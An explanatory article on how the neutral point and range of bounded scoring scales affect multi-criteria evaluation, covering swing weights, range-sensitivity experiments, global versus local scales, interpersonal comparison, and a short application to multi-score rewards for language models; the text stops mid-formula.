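# Neutral points and ranges of bounded utility scales in multi-criteria evaluation and reward design

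## What a score on a bounded scale records

Multi-criteria evaluation is a method of choosing among options that are better in some respects and worse in others. The evaluator lists the respects that matter (the criteria), scores every option on each of them, and combines the scores into a single number using a rule called the aggregation. A household can use this method to choose a flat, and governments use it for larger decisions. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a 1998 study for the US Air Force that compared 43 proposed systems on 134 criteria.

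The scores usually sit on a bounded scale, which has a lowest and a highest mark, such as 0 and 10. These marks do not determine the scale's neutral point, which is the score at which a criterion counts neither for nor against an option, or its range, which is the difference in value between the lowest mark and the highest. An evaluator who leaves them unspecified can rank the options wrongly, or can rank them correctly and still recommend one that is worse than choosing none. The problem belongs to decision analysis, the practice of building such models, and to measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent. It also arises in machine learning, where engineers train language models on rewards that combine several scores.

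### Value functions and the weighted sum

Performance on different criteria may be measured in decibels, euros or minutes to the station, or judged by impression, as with a kitchen. Before anyone can add these up, each criterion needs a value function, a rule that turns performance into a number whose differences represent differences in value. Smith and Dyer take an example from an older textbook, in which a doctor compares cities for her first academic post. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The order of the numbers is her order of preference, and the gaps between them represent how much better she considers one city than another. The gap from Boston to San Francisco is 40 points and the gap from Ann Arbor to Chicago is only 15, so she considers the move from Boston to San Francisco the bigger improvement.

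Squaring all five numbers keeps the cities in the same order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Boston was closer to San Francisco (40 points) than to Ann Arbor (60 points), but after squaring it is 6,400 points below San Francisco and 3,600 above Ann Arbor. The squared numbers still represent what she would choose, but no longer how strongly she prefers it.

With a value function for each criterion, the usual aggregation is the weighted sum

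V = Σ wᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the option's value on criterion i, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The rule is compensatory: a high value on one criterion can offset a low value on another. People tend to read the weights as statements of how important each criterion is. In this kind of model they are something else, as Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2019), in *A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together pairwise comparison tables*, point out, namely rates at which one criterion substitutes for another.

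Adding scores across criteria needs more justification than it usually gets. Smith and Dyer distinguish two conditions. The first, mutual preferential independence, holds when the trade-offs a person makes among some criteria do not depend on the levels of the rest. With three or more criteria, this is what it takes for some additive function to rank the options correctly. To find that function by asking about one criterion at a time, an analyst also needs what they call difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion counts for the same amount whatever the levels of the others.

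Their counterexample is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a function of consumption. Asked for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, this person will naturally answer 0.6. But the only way to turn the product into a sum is to take logarithms, and on the logarithmic scale the halfway point is about 0.447. If an analyst records 0.6, scores the other criteria the same way and adds the results, the model can rank lives in the wrong order, because it gives extra quality the same value in a short life as in a long one, while this person values it more in a long life.

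Some theorists doubt that strength of preference means anything. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who said that if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would respond "by asking what it meant". A choice between two options does not directly reveal how strong the preference is. One reply is to measure strength in money. If the doctor is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, at equal prestige, then Los Angeles is worth $20,000 more to her, and that is a fact about what she would choose. But adding up such amounts requires the $20,000 to stay the same at every salary and every level of prestige, which is difference independence again. The reply therefore gives strength of preference a concrete meaning only where there is a money criterion and each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

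A value function also differs from a utility function, which represents choice under risk. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* describes the two as fundamentally different approaches to measurement, since analysts build a utility function from preferences among gambles and a value function from judgments about strength of preference. Someone may regard the steps from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 10 as equal improvements, yet prefer a certain 5 to a coin toss between 0 and 10. Her value function is then a straight line, while her utility function is curved. *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, a 2015 experiment on a nonmonetary decision, found that its subjects' value and utility functions were not equivalent, and that an S-shaped curve was best at converting one into the other. Value functions are appropriate for bounded scores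 of options with certain outcomes.

### Which numbers could have been different

How much a number means depends on how freely we could replace it with another. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) therefore classifies scales by which transformations leave them equally good.

An ordinal scale can be transformed in any way that preserves order. Stevens's standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, which records which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. Averages of ordinal numbers are therefore questionable. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were strictly ordinal, although he conceded that averaging their values often led to fruitful results.

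An interval scale permits only transformations of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit uses a = 9/5 and b = 32. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Because 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, it is meaningless to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as warm" as 10. But the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20 on both scales (20 against 10 degrees in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) characterizes interval scales by the fact that the ratio of any two intervals does not depend on the unit or the zero point.

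Measurements on a ratio scale can be converted to another unit only by multiplying them by a positive constant, as when converting inches to centimetres. The quantity being measured determines the zero, and statements such as "twice as long" hold in every unit.

Value functions like the doctor's are interval scales, as thermometer scales are. Dyer and Sarin (1979) showed in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* that preference differences yield such a scale. The doctor could have given Ann Arbor −60, Chicago −45, Los Angeles −20, Boston 0 and San Francisco 40 without changing any comparison of her preferences. Ann Arbor's original score of 0 is therefore no evidence that she would dislike living there. It scored 0 because her scale assigned 0 to the worst of the five cities on her list.

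### The neutral point and the range

An interval scale leaves two numbers free, a multiplier a and a constant b. Labreuche and Grabisch (2018) note in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* that fixing two points therefore determines the entire scale. Calling the ends of a scale 0 and 10 only sets the notation. A reader can't tell from those labels how good a 10 is, how bad a 0 is, or whether a 0 is bad at all.

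Suppose that the scorer has spaced the marks evenly, so that each point on a criterion adds the same amount of value, and that values on all criteria share a common unit, with zero value meaning neither good nor bad. A score s then has the value

v(s) = v(0) + (s / 10) · R

where R = v(10) − v(0) is the range. The neutral point is the score n at which v(n) = 0, which gives n = −10 · v(0) / R. So the two missing facts are R and n, and whoever knows both can turn any score into a value. The common unit itself remains a convention. Doubling every value on every criterion changes nothing, and what matters about a range is its size relative to the other ranges. Nor does the neutral point have to lie between 0 and 10: if even the lowest mark is welcome, n is negative.

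The number 0 has no meaning of its own on a utility scale, and two papers with overlapping authors define it differently. Labreuche and Grabisch use what they call a unipolar scale, where 0 is a level the decision maker finds completely unacceptable and 1 is a level that is perfectly satisfactory. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) uses a bipolar scale, where 0 is a level that is "neither good nor bad, neither attractive nor repulsive" and negative numbers are bad. Both choices are legitimate, but putting 0 at neutral uses one of the interval scale's two free numbers to record a fact about the decision maker. This turns the interval scale into a ratio scale and lets an analyst call an option attractive or repulsive in itself, not just better or worse than another option.

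The neutral point can be hard to agree on. Surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and charity evaluators want to know which rating marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) identifies problems with both obvious answers, 5 and 0. If it is 5, extending the lives of the many people who rate theirs below 5 makes things worse. If it is 0, no life can count as bad, even one of constant agony, because the scale has no values below 0. The choice of neutral point can therefore greatly change the advice to someone who wants to save lives, even when the ratings are the same.

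### Two flats

A tenant is choosing between two flats and cares about quietness and the kitchen. She scores each flat from 0 to 10 on both criteria, then converts the scores to values on which her current flat counts as zero. The worst quietness score would mean a miserable flat and the best only a modest improvement, so the value of quietness ranges from −8 to +2. The kitchen matters much less to her, and its value ranges from −1 to +1. Each extra point for quietness therefore adds 1 to a flat's value, and each extra point for the kitchen adds 0.2.

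Flat A scores 9 for quietness and 2 for the kitchen. Flat B scores 5 for quietness and 9 for the kitchen. Adding the scores gives 11 for A and 14 for B, so B appears clearly better.

Adding the values instead ranks flat A first. Flat A is worth −8 + 9 = +1 for quietness and −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 for its kitchen, for a total of +0.4. Flat B is worth −8 + 5 = −3 for quietness and −1 + 1.8 = +0.8 for its kitchen, for a total of −2.2. The plain sum was wrong because it counted every point equally, although flat B's seven extra kitchen points are worth only 1.4 and flat A's four extra quietness points are worth 4.

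Weighting each criterion by its range corrects the ranking. Quietness has a range of 10 and the kitchen a range of 2, so their weights are 10/12 and 2/12. Flat A then scores 7.83 and flat B 5.67. Decision analysts call these swing weights, because each reflects the value of moving from the bottom of a scale to the top.

| | Quietness | Kitchen | Plain sum | Range-weighted score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
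| Flat A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7.83 | +0.4 |
| Flat B | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5.67 | −2.2 |
| Neutral on both | 8 | 5 | 13 | 7.5 | 0 |

The last row of the table comes from the formula for n: quietness is neutral at 8 and the kitchen at 5. Weighted by range, that gives 7.5. A reader who sees 5.67 on a scale from 0 to 10 will probably take flat B for slightly better than middling, on the assumption that 5 is the dividing line. In fact the tenant would be better off staying where she is. Flat A, at 7.83, only just clears the bar. (The plain sum gets this wrong as well: the neutral total is 13, which puts B above it and A below.)

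Knowing the ranges was enough to rank A above B. A flat's total value is the sum of the values at the bottom of each scale, here −8 − 1 = −9, plus the contribution of the points it scored. The −9 is the same for every flat, so it does not affect how they compare. Suppose quietness had run from −3 to +7 instead. The range is still 10, the weighted scores are still 7.83 and 5.67, and A still beats B. But A is now worth +5.4 and B +2.8, and the tenant should be glad to get either. She also needs the neutral point to work out which of these two situations she is in, because the scores and ranges are the same in both.

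### Rewards made of several scores

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, the reward, for each attempt it makes, and adjusts so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. For a language model, the reward often combines several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for tone. An engineer who scores both from 0 to 10 and adds them has decided, perhaps without noticing, that going from 0 to 10 on tone is worth as much as going from 0 to 10 on accuracy. The sum also doesn't determine how high a total must be for an answer to be worth giving. Scores derived from comparisons don't determine this either. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Suppes and Zinnes set out for choices between pairs, the probability of preferring a to b is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), and multiplying every v by the same positive number changes none of the probabilities. A reward model, the trained model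 that scores answers, usually works with the logarithm of v, so this multiplication adds a constant to every reward. The zero of the reward therefore remains undetermined however many pairs of answers people compare. The unit reflects how consistently they preferred one answer to another, which may not match how much the difference mattered to them.

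## Why weights must reflect the range of each scale

The tenant choosing between two flats needed weights of 10/12 and 2/12 because one of her scales covered five times as much value as the other. A weight is therefore correct only for the scale's current endpoints. If someone moves them, the weight has to change too, but most people who use these methods change it too little or not at all.

### How much the weight must change

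*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) gives the example of an apartment hunter who cares about rent and the distance to work. A cut in rent from $300 to $280 is worth as much to her as a cut in distance from 15 miles to 5. Both of her scales run from 0 to 100, and the lower rent gains 10 points while the shorter commute gains 50. Since 10 rent points are worth as much as 50 distance points, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the distance scale had run only from 15 miles to 5, the same cut in distance would gain 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though her preferences had not changed.

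The general rule follows in a few lines. Let a criterion have weight w and a value function v that runs from 0 at the worst level on the scale to 1 at the best. An option that improves from level y to level x gains w · [v(x) − v(y)] in the total. An analyst then picks two new ends that lie closer together, and writes v′ for the new value function, which again runs from 0 to 1. Both functions describe the same preferences, so differences on one are a fixed multiple T of differences on the other:

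v(x) − v(y) = T · [v′(x) − v′(y)]

To find T, let x and y be the new ends. The bracket on the right is then 1, so T is the share of the old scale's value that lies between the new ends. If the old range is R and the new one r, then T = r/R. Multiplying both sides by w gives

w · [v(x) − v(y)] = (w · r/R) · [v′(x) − v′(y)]

The left side is what the improvement contributed before the change. For it to contribute the same amount afterwards, the new weight must be w · r/R. The rule also applies when a scale gets longer, which makes r/R greater than 1.

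Weights usually add up to 1, so the analyst finishes by dividing each corrected weight by their total:

wᵢ′ = wᵢTᵢ / Σ wⱼTⱼ

Because the weights must sum to 1, a criterion's final weight doesn't shrink in proportion to its range. If a criterion has a weight of 0.7 and its range halves, its new weight is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.3), or about 0.54.

R and r are amounts of value, and they can be replaced by dollars or square metres only if the value function is a straight line. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government, gives an example of a nonlinear value function, in which extra office space adds less value once an office reaches about 250 square metres. If a scale from 100 to 400 square metres is shortened to run from 250 to 400, it keeps half of its range in square metres but less than half of its range in value, so its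 weight should fall by more than half before renormalising.

### Importance and swing

Asking "How important is price?" is a poor way to set a weight, because the answer can't take account of how much the options differ in price. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a buyer with a shortlist of five cars. If the cars differ in price by only £200, price should get a low weight, however much she cares about money in general. If they differ by £2,000, it should get a higher weight, unless she is very rich. To find the right weight, an analyst asks about the swing from one end of each scale to the other, comparing how much she would value going from the most expensive of these cars to the cheapest with how much she would value going from the least safe to the safest.

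The UK government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in May 2024, requires officials to ask the swing question and forbids them to base weights on relative importance alone. It gives the example of choosing a family car. Safety would rightly get a large weight if considered in isolation, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it does little to separate them and its weight should be much lower.

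The procedure runs as follows:

1. On each criterion, the group gives 100 to the best option and 0 to the worst, and places the other options in between.
2. The group picks the criterion on which the move from worst to best matters most, and gives it 100 points.
3. It compares the swing on every other criterion with this one. A swing that matters half as much gets 50 points.
4. The analyst divides the points by their total to get the weights, then multiplies and adds.
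5. The group tries other weights to see whether the order of the options holds.

The government illustrates this with four options for encouraging innovation in high-end manufacturing. Criterion 2 has the biggest swing, so its weight is 50 percent. Criterion 1 has half that swing and a weight of 25 percent, while criteria 3 and 4 have weights of 10 and 15 percent. Option A comes first with a score of 85, followed by C with 78.5, D with 32.5 and B with 10.

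Members of a group can disagree about the judgment in step 3. The Department for Communities and Local Government recommends that everyone write down a weight before any discussion. Those with the highest and lowest weights then explain their reasons, and a general discussion follows. Afterward, a smaller group, usually the decision maker or her representatives, sets the final weight.

The department's manual also gives the example of the Jones family, who are buying a toaster. Fred Jones cares most about even toasting. His daughter Caroline points out that the family has already ruled out every toaster below the top two ratings for evenness, so the worst one left is nearly as good as the best. Evenness therefore gets 15 points out of 100, while the £12 difference between the cheapest and most expensive toasters gets 30. Fred remains uneasy about this, and the experiments below show that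 many people share his unease.

Decision analysts also use a trade-off method, which doesn't ask for weights directly. As Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) describe it in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, the decision maker compares two imaginary options that differ on only two criteria. She adjusts one of the levels until she likes both options equally. Suppose she is indifferent between an option that has the best level on criterion 1 and the worst on criterion 2, and an option that scores 0.4 on criterion 1 and has the best level on criterion 2. Then w₁ = 0.4w₁ + w₂, so w₂ is 0.6 times w₁. The equation takes the ranges into account, but the analyst needs to know the value functions first.

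### An option that nobody chooses

The government's procedure uses local scales, whose ends are the worst and best of the options being compared. Adding or removing an option can therefore move an end. If the weights stay fixed when that happens, adding an option that has no chance of being chosen can reverse the order of two better ones.

A little extra arithmetic on the government's illustrative scores gives this result. In its sensitivity analysis, the four criteria have weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent. Option A scores 100, 75, 75 and 100 on them, and option C scores 80, 100, 40 and 30. (An earlier table in the guidance lists C's first score as 40, but the rankings use 80.) Suppose an analyst first sets the ends of each scale from options A, C and D, without B. A then beats C easily. The analyst then adds B and resets the ends but keeps the same weights. B finishes last, and C now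 ranks ahead of A.

| | A, C and D only | B added, same weights | B removed, weights corrected by r/R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80.8 | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Option B | – | 12.0 | – |
| Option C | 70.0 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| Option D | 12.9 | 27.0 | 9.9 |

Adding B changes the order because B is much worse than the other options on criteria 1, 3 and 4. This lowers the bottom of those scales, so the other options score closer together near the top. A's lead over C falls from 50 points to 20 on criterion 1, from 58 to 35 on criterion 3, and from 100 to 70 on criterion 4. C leads A only on criterion 2, where D is the worst option with or without B, so that lead remains 25 points.

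The correct order depends on which swings the group considered when it set the weights. If it judged them with B on the list, C is the better option, and removing B should not change that. Removing B multiplies the ranges by 0.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.7, and once the analyst multiplies the weights by the same numbers, C is ahead again, as the last column shows. If the group judged the swings among A, C and D alone, A is better, and the analyst who added B without changing the weights has ranked the wrong option first.

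The order of work matters here. The government lets analysts discard an option that is worse than another on every criterion, as B is worse than A. Doing this before the group weighs the swings is harmless. Discarding it afterwards and stretching the scales to fit the remaining options is not, unless someone also corrects the weights. (Engineers who divide each reward by its spread in the current batch of answers also let the options at hand set the scale.)

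### Three cars

The same mistake can lead to the wrong choice even when no option is added or removed. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, imagines a buyer who gives price an importance weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each.

| | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
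| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

The Accord is the best car on every criterion except price, and it costs only $200 more than the cheapest car, the Cavalier. But a local scale gives the Cavalier 10 for price and the Accord 0. If the importance weights are unchanged, the Accord scores 3.0, the Saturn 4.08 and the Cavalier 7.0. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, but three scores of 10, each weighted 0.1, add up to 3.0.) The buyer therefore chooses the Cavalier, the worst car on the list, to save a little over one percent of the price.

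Correcting the weights requires knowing what price range the buyer had in mind when she gave price a weight of 0.7. Monat assumes $8,000. The three cars' prices span only $200, so r/R is 0.025 and the weight falls from 0.7 to 0.0175 before renormalising. The other weights shrink much less, since Monat's corrected values imply factors of 0.3 for performance and style and 0.2 for fuel economy. After renormalising, price weighs 0.179, fuel economy 0.205, and performance and style 0.308 each. The Accord now scores 8.21, the Saturn 2.44 and the Cavalier 1.79.

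Real people tend to land somewhere between no correction and the full one. The range sensitivity index, which von Nitzsch and Weber introduced in 1993, measures how far they get. It works with odds, meaning a weight divided by 1 minus that weight, and compares the change a person made with the change she should have made:

index = (odds of the new weight − odds of the old weight) / (odds of the correct weight − odds of the old weight)

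An index of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Monat tries weights of 0.507 for price, 0.132 for fuel economy, and 0.181 each for performance and style. The price weight gives an index of 0.62, and the Cavalier still wins.

| | Uncorrected | Partly corrected | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on price | 0.70 | 0.507 | 0.179 |
| Accord | 3.00 | 4.94 | 8.21 |
| Saturn | 4.08 | 3.47 | 2.44 |
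| Cavalier | 7.00 | 5.07 | 1.79 |

It wins narrowly. The Accord scores 0 on price and 10 on every other criterion, and the Cavalier scores the reverse. The Cavalier therefore beats the Accord whenever price has more than half the total weight, which happens when the index is below about 0.63. Monat made the example hard on purpose by putting a heavy weight on a criterion where the options barely differ. He accepts that in many other cases poor adjustment does not change the recommendation.

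### Do people adjust their weights?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran the earliest of these experiments with data reported for each subject. Students at the University of Southern California weighted six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a liquefied natural gas plant. They used a common technique in which the least important criterion gets 10 points and the others get multiples of that. Then they saw both problems again with the range of one criterion changed. For example, some students first saw a range of 0 to 15 break-ins per year and later 0 to 20, while the rest saw the two ranges in the opposite order. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt explicitly instructed the students to take ranges into account.

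Of the 24 students, four could not follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 new weights, of which 19 changed in the right direction, about what chance would produce, and only one had the correct value. Even so, the students' revised weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases.

The required changes in this experiment were modest, so careless reweighting could have hidden them. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore ran a second experiment in which the change was hard to miss. They showed 69 students three cars that differed only in gas mileage and weight, and told them that mileage was twice as important as weight. Then they doubled the mileage figures from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60. This should raise the ratio of the importance weights from 2:1 to 4:1.

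In a group of 34 students, 24 said the weights should stay as they were, and five gave exactly the right answer. In the other group, whose instructions presumed a change, 14 students moved the weight in the wrong direction, only seven moved it in the right one, and many of the rest could not produce weights that added up to 1. Some of the 14 may have been thinking about fuel consumption. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so the range had halved in gallons even though it had doubled in miles per gallon. Their answer was still wrong, because the experimenters' scores made every extra mile per gallon equally valuable, but it suggests that the students were confused about more than arithmetic.

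Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) compared weights that people gave directly as ratios with weights inferred by regression. People adjusted their weights too little to the attribute ranges under both methods, but the regression weights were less biased. Monat, who collected index values for this adjustment from the literature, reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler had the same mean.

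Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three weighting methods in two experiments. Direct importance weights did not respond to the range. Swing weights and trade-off weights did, though less than they should have. Monat gives the index values as 0.12 for direct importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people become more sensitive to ranges the more a task forces them to compare value across criteria. Answering "How important is price?" hardly requires such a comparison, while answering a trade-off question consists entirely of making one.

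A later experiment by Lin (2013), reported in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, supports him. Lin tested swing weights, trade-offs, direct ratios and the analytic hierarchy process, in which people state for each pair of criteria how many times more important one is than the other. Weights from the hierarchy process and direct ratios were significantly less sensitive to the range than those from swing weights and trade-offs, even though Lin used a version of the hierarchy process meant to reduce the bias.

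The frequently cited experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991) are weaker evidence that people fail to adjust weights to the range than they seem. Monat counts them as such evidence, reporting that weights did not respond to the range in five of the six experiments. But Beattie and Baron had people rate whole options that varied on two attributes, which measures the trade-off between the attributes themselves. How many miles of commuting a dollar of rent is worth should not depend on which apartments are on the list. Only the weight on a rescaled 0-to-10 score should depend on that. On this reading, the results of five of the six experiments matched what the theory prescribes. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that meant nothing to the subjects beforehand. Beattie and Baron thought it reasonable for people to use the range in that case, since they had little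 else to go on.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that people leave weights unchanged when the ranges change because the word "importance" suggests something stable that they carry from one situation to the next. Monat adds that many people dislike the idea that their values depend on the shortlist. Someone who says that safety matters most and then gives it a weight of 0.05 feels like a hypocrite, even if all the cars are equally safe. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people also fail to adjust weights because they answer in round numbers. When the least important criterion gets 10 points by convention, people easily fall into using only multiples of ten and may never make a correction that calls for 13 points.

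Swing weights and trade-offs respond better to the range, but they also have faults. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1991), Borcherding and colleagues compared four methods by asking 200 people to weight criteria for nuclear waste sites. The trade-off method was the least internally consistent. Swing weights were quite consistent, but they disagreed with the weights given by managers at the US Department of Energy, which cast doubt on their usefulness. Pricing out, in which people put a price on each improvement, produced the weights closest to the managers'. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's results were more reassuring. They had 407 participants evaluate jobs that the participants had chosen themselves, and for 69 percent of the participants, all five weighting methods put the same job first.

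Ranges also influence what people buy. According to the economic theory of *relative thinking*, a given price difference looks smaller when the prices on offer are more spread out. In *Range Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022), Somerville tested this in the laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, and the average participant was willing to pay around 17 percent more. A fixed weight on a local scale has the same effect, because each dollar counts for half as much when the range doubles. The failure to adjust weights therefore can't be entirely an artefact of questionnaires. How much a range distorts judgment also seems to depend on the attribute. Yeung and Soman, in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (2005), argue that when ranges widen, preference shifts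 towards the option with more of the attribute that is easy to evaluate.

An analyst wants to measure what a dollar is really worth to a buyer, but the answer may depend partly on which prices the buyer has just seen. This is a problem for every weighting method.

### Keeping importance and fixing the ends

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt proposed two remedies in 1978, and the field has been divided between them since. The first is to drop the word "importance" and ask people to compare swings or make trade-offs. The second is to let people judge importance as they naturally do, but define each scale over a plausible set of options instead of the available set. The UK government has adopted the first, while Monat argues for the second.

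A scale whose ends don't depend on the options at hand is a global scale. Monat would ask the car buyer which price she considers excellent and which terrible. If she says $12,000 and $20,000, those become 10 and 0, and the three cars score 4.875, 5 and 5.125 for price. A $200 difference now looks like a $200 difference. With fuel economy on a scale from 12 to 35 miles per gallon, performance and style as rated, and the original weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the Accord scores 5.52, the Saturn 4.98 and the Cavalier 4.92. (Monat's own totals differ because he changes the weights and keeps local scores for performance and style, but the order is the same.)

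A global scale also prevents the reversal that option B caused, provided that new options don't move its ends. The Department for Communities and Local Government agrees that global scales accommodate new options more easily, but it prefers local scales because global ones require extra judgments about the extremes and make weights harder to construct. It says that in principle the choice "should make no difference to the ranking of options". That is true if the weights are right, since r/R converts one kind of weight into the other.

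Monat argues that the weights are not right in practice. He had 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute evaluate three cars much like those above, using both importance weights on global scales and swing weights on local ones. With global scales, the Accord ranked first and the Saturn ranked above the Cavalier for everyone. With local scales, the Accord did not rank first for one person, and the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn for six. An experiment with plasma televisions gave a similar result, and one with electric guitars showed little difference between the methods.

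The best evidence in his paper comes from the people whose two rankings disagreed. In the car experiment, their median swing weight for price was 0.33, almost the same as their median importance weight of 0.36. Among those whose rankings agreed, the median swing weight was 0.11. The first group apparently answered the swing question as if it were about importance.

The experiment does not compare the methods fairly, though, because it favors any method that makes price differences tiny. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier and was better by one mile per gallon and one point of style. Monat counts a preference for the Saturn as correct, but a buyer who would rather have the $100 has made no mistake. On typical global scales, the Cavalier could hardly have won. It led by 0.08 points on price and trailed by a full point on style, so even if fuel economy counted for nothing, price would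 have needed 13 times the weight of style to put the Cavalier ahead.

Monat distinguishes several kinds of global scale by where their ends come from, and illustrates them with the price of a dozen eggs. Someone drawing on experience might set the ends at 80 cents and $3.50, while someone drawing on imagination might choose 10 cents and $10. A difference of 30 cents is worth 1.1 points on the first scale and 0.3 on the second, so with the same importance weight, it counts for more than three times as much on the narrower scale. About half of the responses from Monat's subjects cited experience and two fifths cited imagination, and the less people knew about a product, the more they relied on imagination. Some used one basis for the top of a scale and another for the bottom.

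The answers to the car questions varied just as widely. The price that people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the price they called excellent from $10,000 to $22,000. A buyer who considers $22,000 terrible would score all three cars below zero on price, since they cost about $23,000. If price weighs 0.7 and style 0.1, one point of style is worth about $114 when the price scale spans $8,000, but $714 when it runs from $10,000 to $60,000. The buyer never stated either value, and at least one would probably surprise her.

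Less extreme endpoints would also change the ranking in the original example. If the buyer had called $14,000 excellent and $18,000 terrible, the Cavalier would have ranked above the Saturn. The Accord, however, would stay ahead of the Cavalier until the price scale narrowed to about $1,800 between its endpoints.

A global scale stops the ends from moving with the shortlist, but the weight still has to match the ends. Monat suggests that it already does, because people who call price twice as important as style have an unstated range in mind for each, and the analyst only has to elicit these ranges. If so, an importance weight is a swing weight on a longer scale, and the dispute is mostly about which question people find easier. But people with wider ranges in mind would then have to give larger weights, and Monat leaves the idea for future work to test. The one relevant result is discouraging,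 since von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for ranges that they specified. Monat objects that they never asked people for the global extremes, so the intuitive ranges were local.

An analyst can combine the two remedies by using swing weights on a global scale. This counts the range only once, although Monat suspects that it would count the range twice and so doubts that the remedies should be combined. The weight is the value of the whole range, and the score is the fraction of that range an option covers. If the full $8,000 is worth 0.7, then $200, a fortieth of it, is worth 0.0175, the same figure as in the correction above. Because the ends of the scale are written down, nobody has to guess what range the person had in mind.

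If the shortlisted options turn out to span narrower ranges than expected, the analyst can recalculate the weights, since people are bad at adjusting them by judgement. Otway and Edwards did this in 1977 for nuclear waste sites, because the experts had set their weights for ranges that were often much wider than those of the actual sites. They multiplied each weight by r/R, the actual range divided by the assumed one, and renormalised, rather than asking the experts for new weights.

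## Whether the ends of a scale mean the same for every person

One person can set swing weights by comparing the swings herself, but when the scores come from different people, nobody can make that comparison. Ira knows how much better his best option is than his worst, and Jill knows the same about hers, but neither has experienced both. Yet anyone who averages their ratings treats Ira's 10 as equal to Jill's.

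That average could rest on any of three claims. The first is that Ira and Jill use the numbers in the same way, so they would give the same answer if they were equally well off. The second is that the difference in value between best and worst is as large for Ira as for Jill. The third is that the two should be counted as if that difference were equal, whether or not it is. None of these claims implies another. Two people can use the numbers in the same way although one has far more at stake, and an election official counts each ballot once without assuming that all voters care equally.

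Greaves and Lederman illustrate two kinds of comparison that an evaluator might need. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, which is a comparison of levels. The gap between them was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't, which is a comparison of units. An evaluator who adds up values to rank options for a fixed group of people needs to compare only units, just as the tenant needed only the ranges to rank her two flats.

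### How people use the numbers

We can't tell from people's choices whether their utility scales share a unit. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, imagines an observer who knows everything a group of people would choose, including among gambles. The observer could construct an interval scale for each person, but would be free to pick a different zero and unit for each.

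List then lets the observer use more evidence, such as facial expressions, heartbeats, neural activity and what people say. This evidence helps only if utility produces these signs in the same way in everyone. If someone multiplies all of Jill's utilities by 10 and assumes that she shows a tenth as much of what she feels, the revised account fits the evidence just as well. The economist John Harsanyi thought it bad science to assume a hidden difference between people who behave alike, but a sceptic would reply that there is no scientific reason to assume a hidden sameness either. List concludes that comparisons are possible but require an assumption that evidence alone can't establish.

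Researchers can partly test whether the ends of a scale mean the same to every survey respondent by asking questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) used such questions, which they call calibration questions, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. If two people answer the same calibration question differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

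The correction has two parts, a shifter for where a person centres the scale and a stretcher for how widely she spreads her answers. In symbols, a person who wants to report a level w gives the score

s = a + b · w

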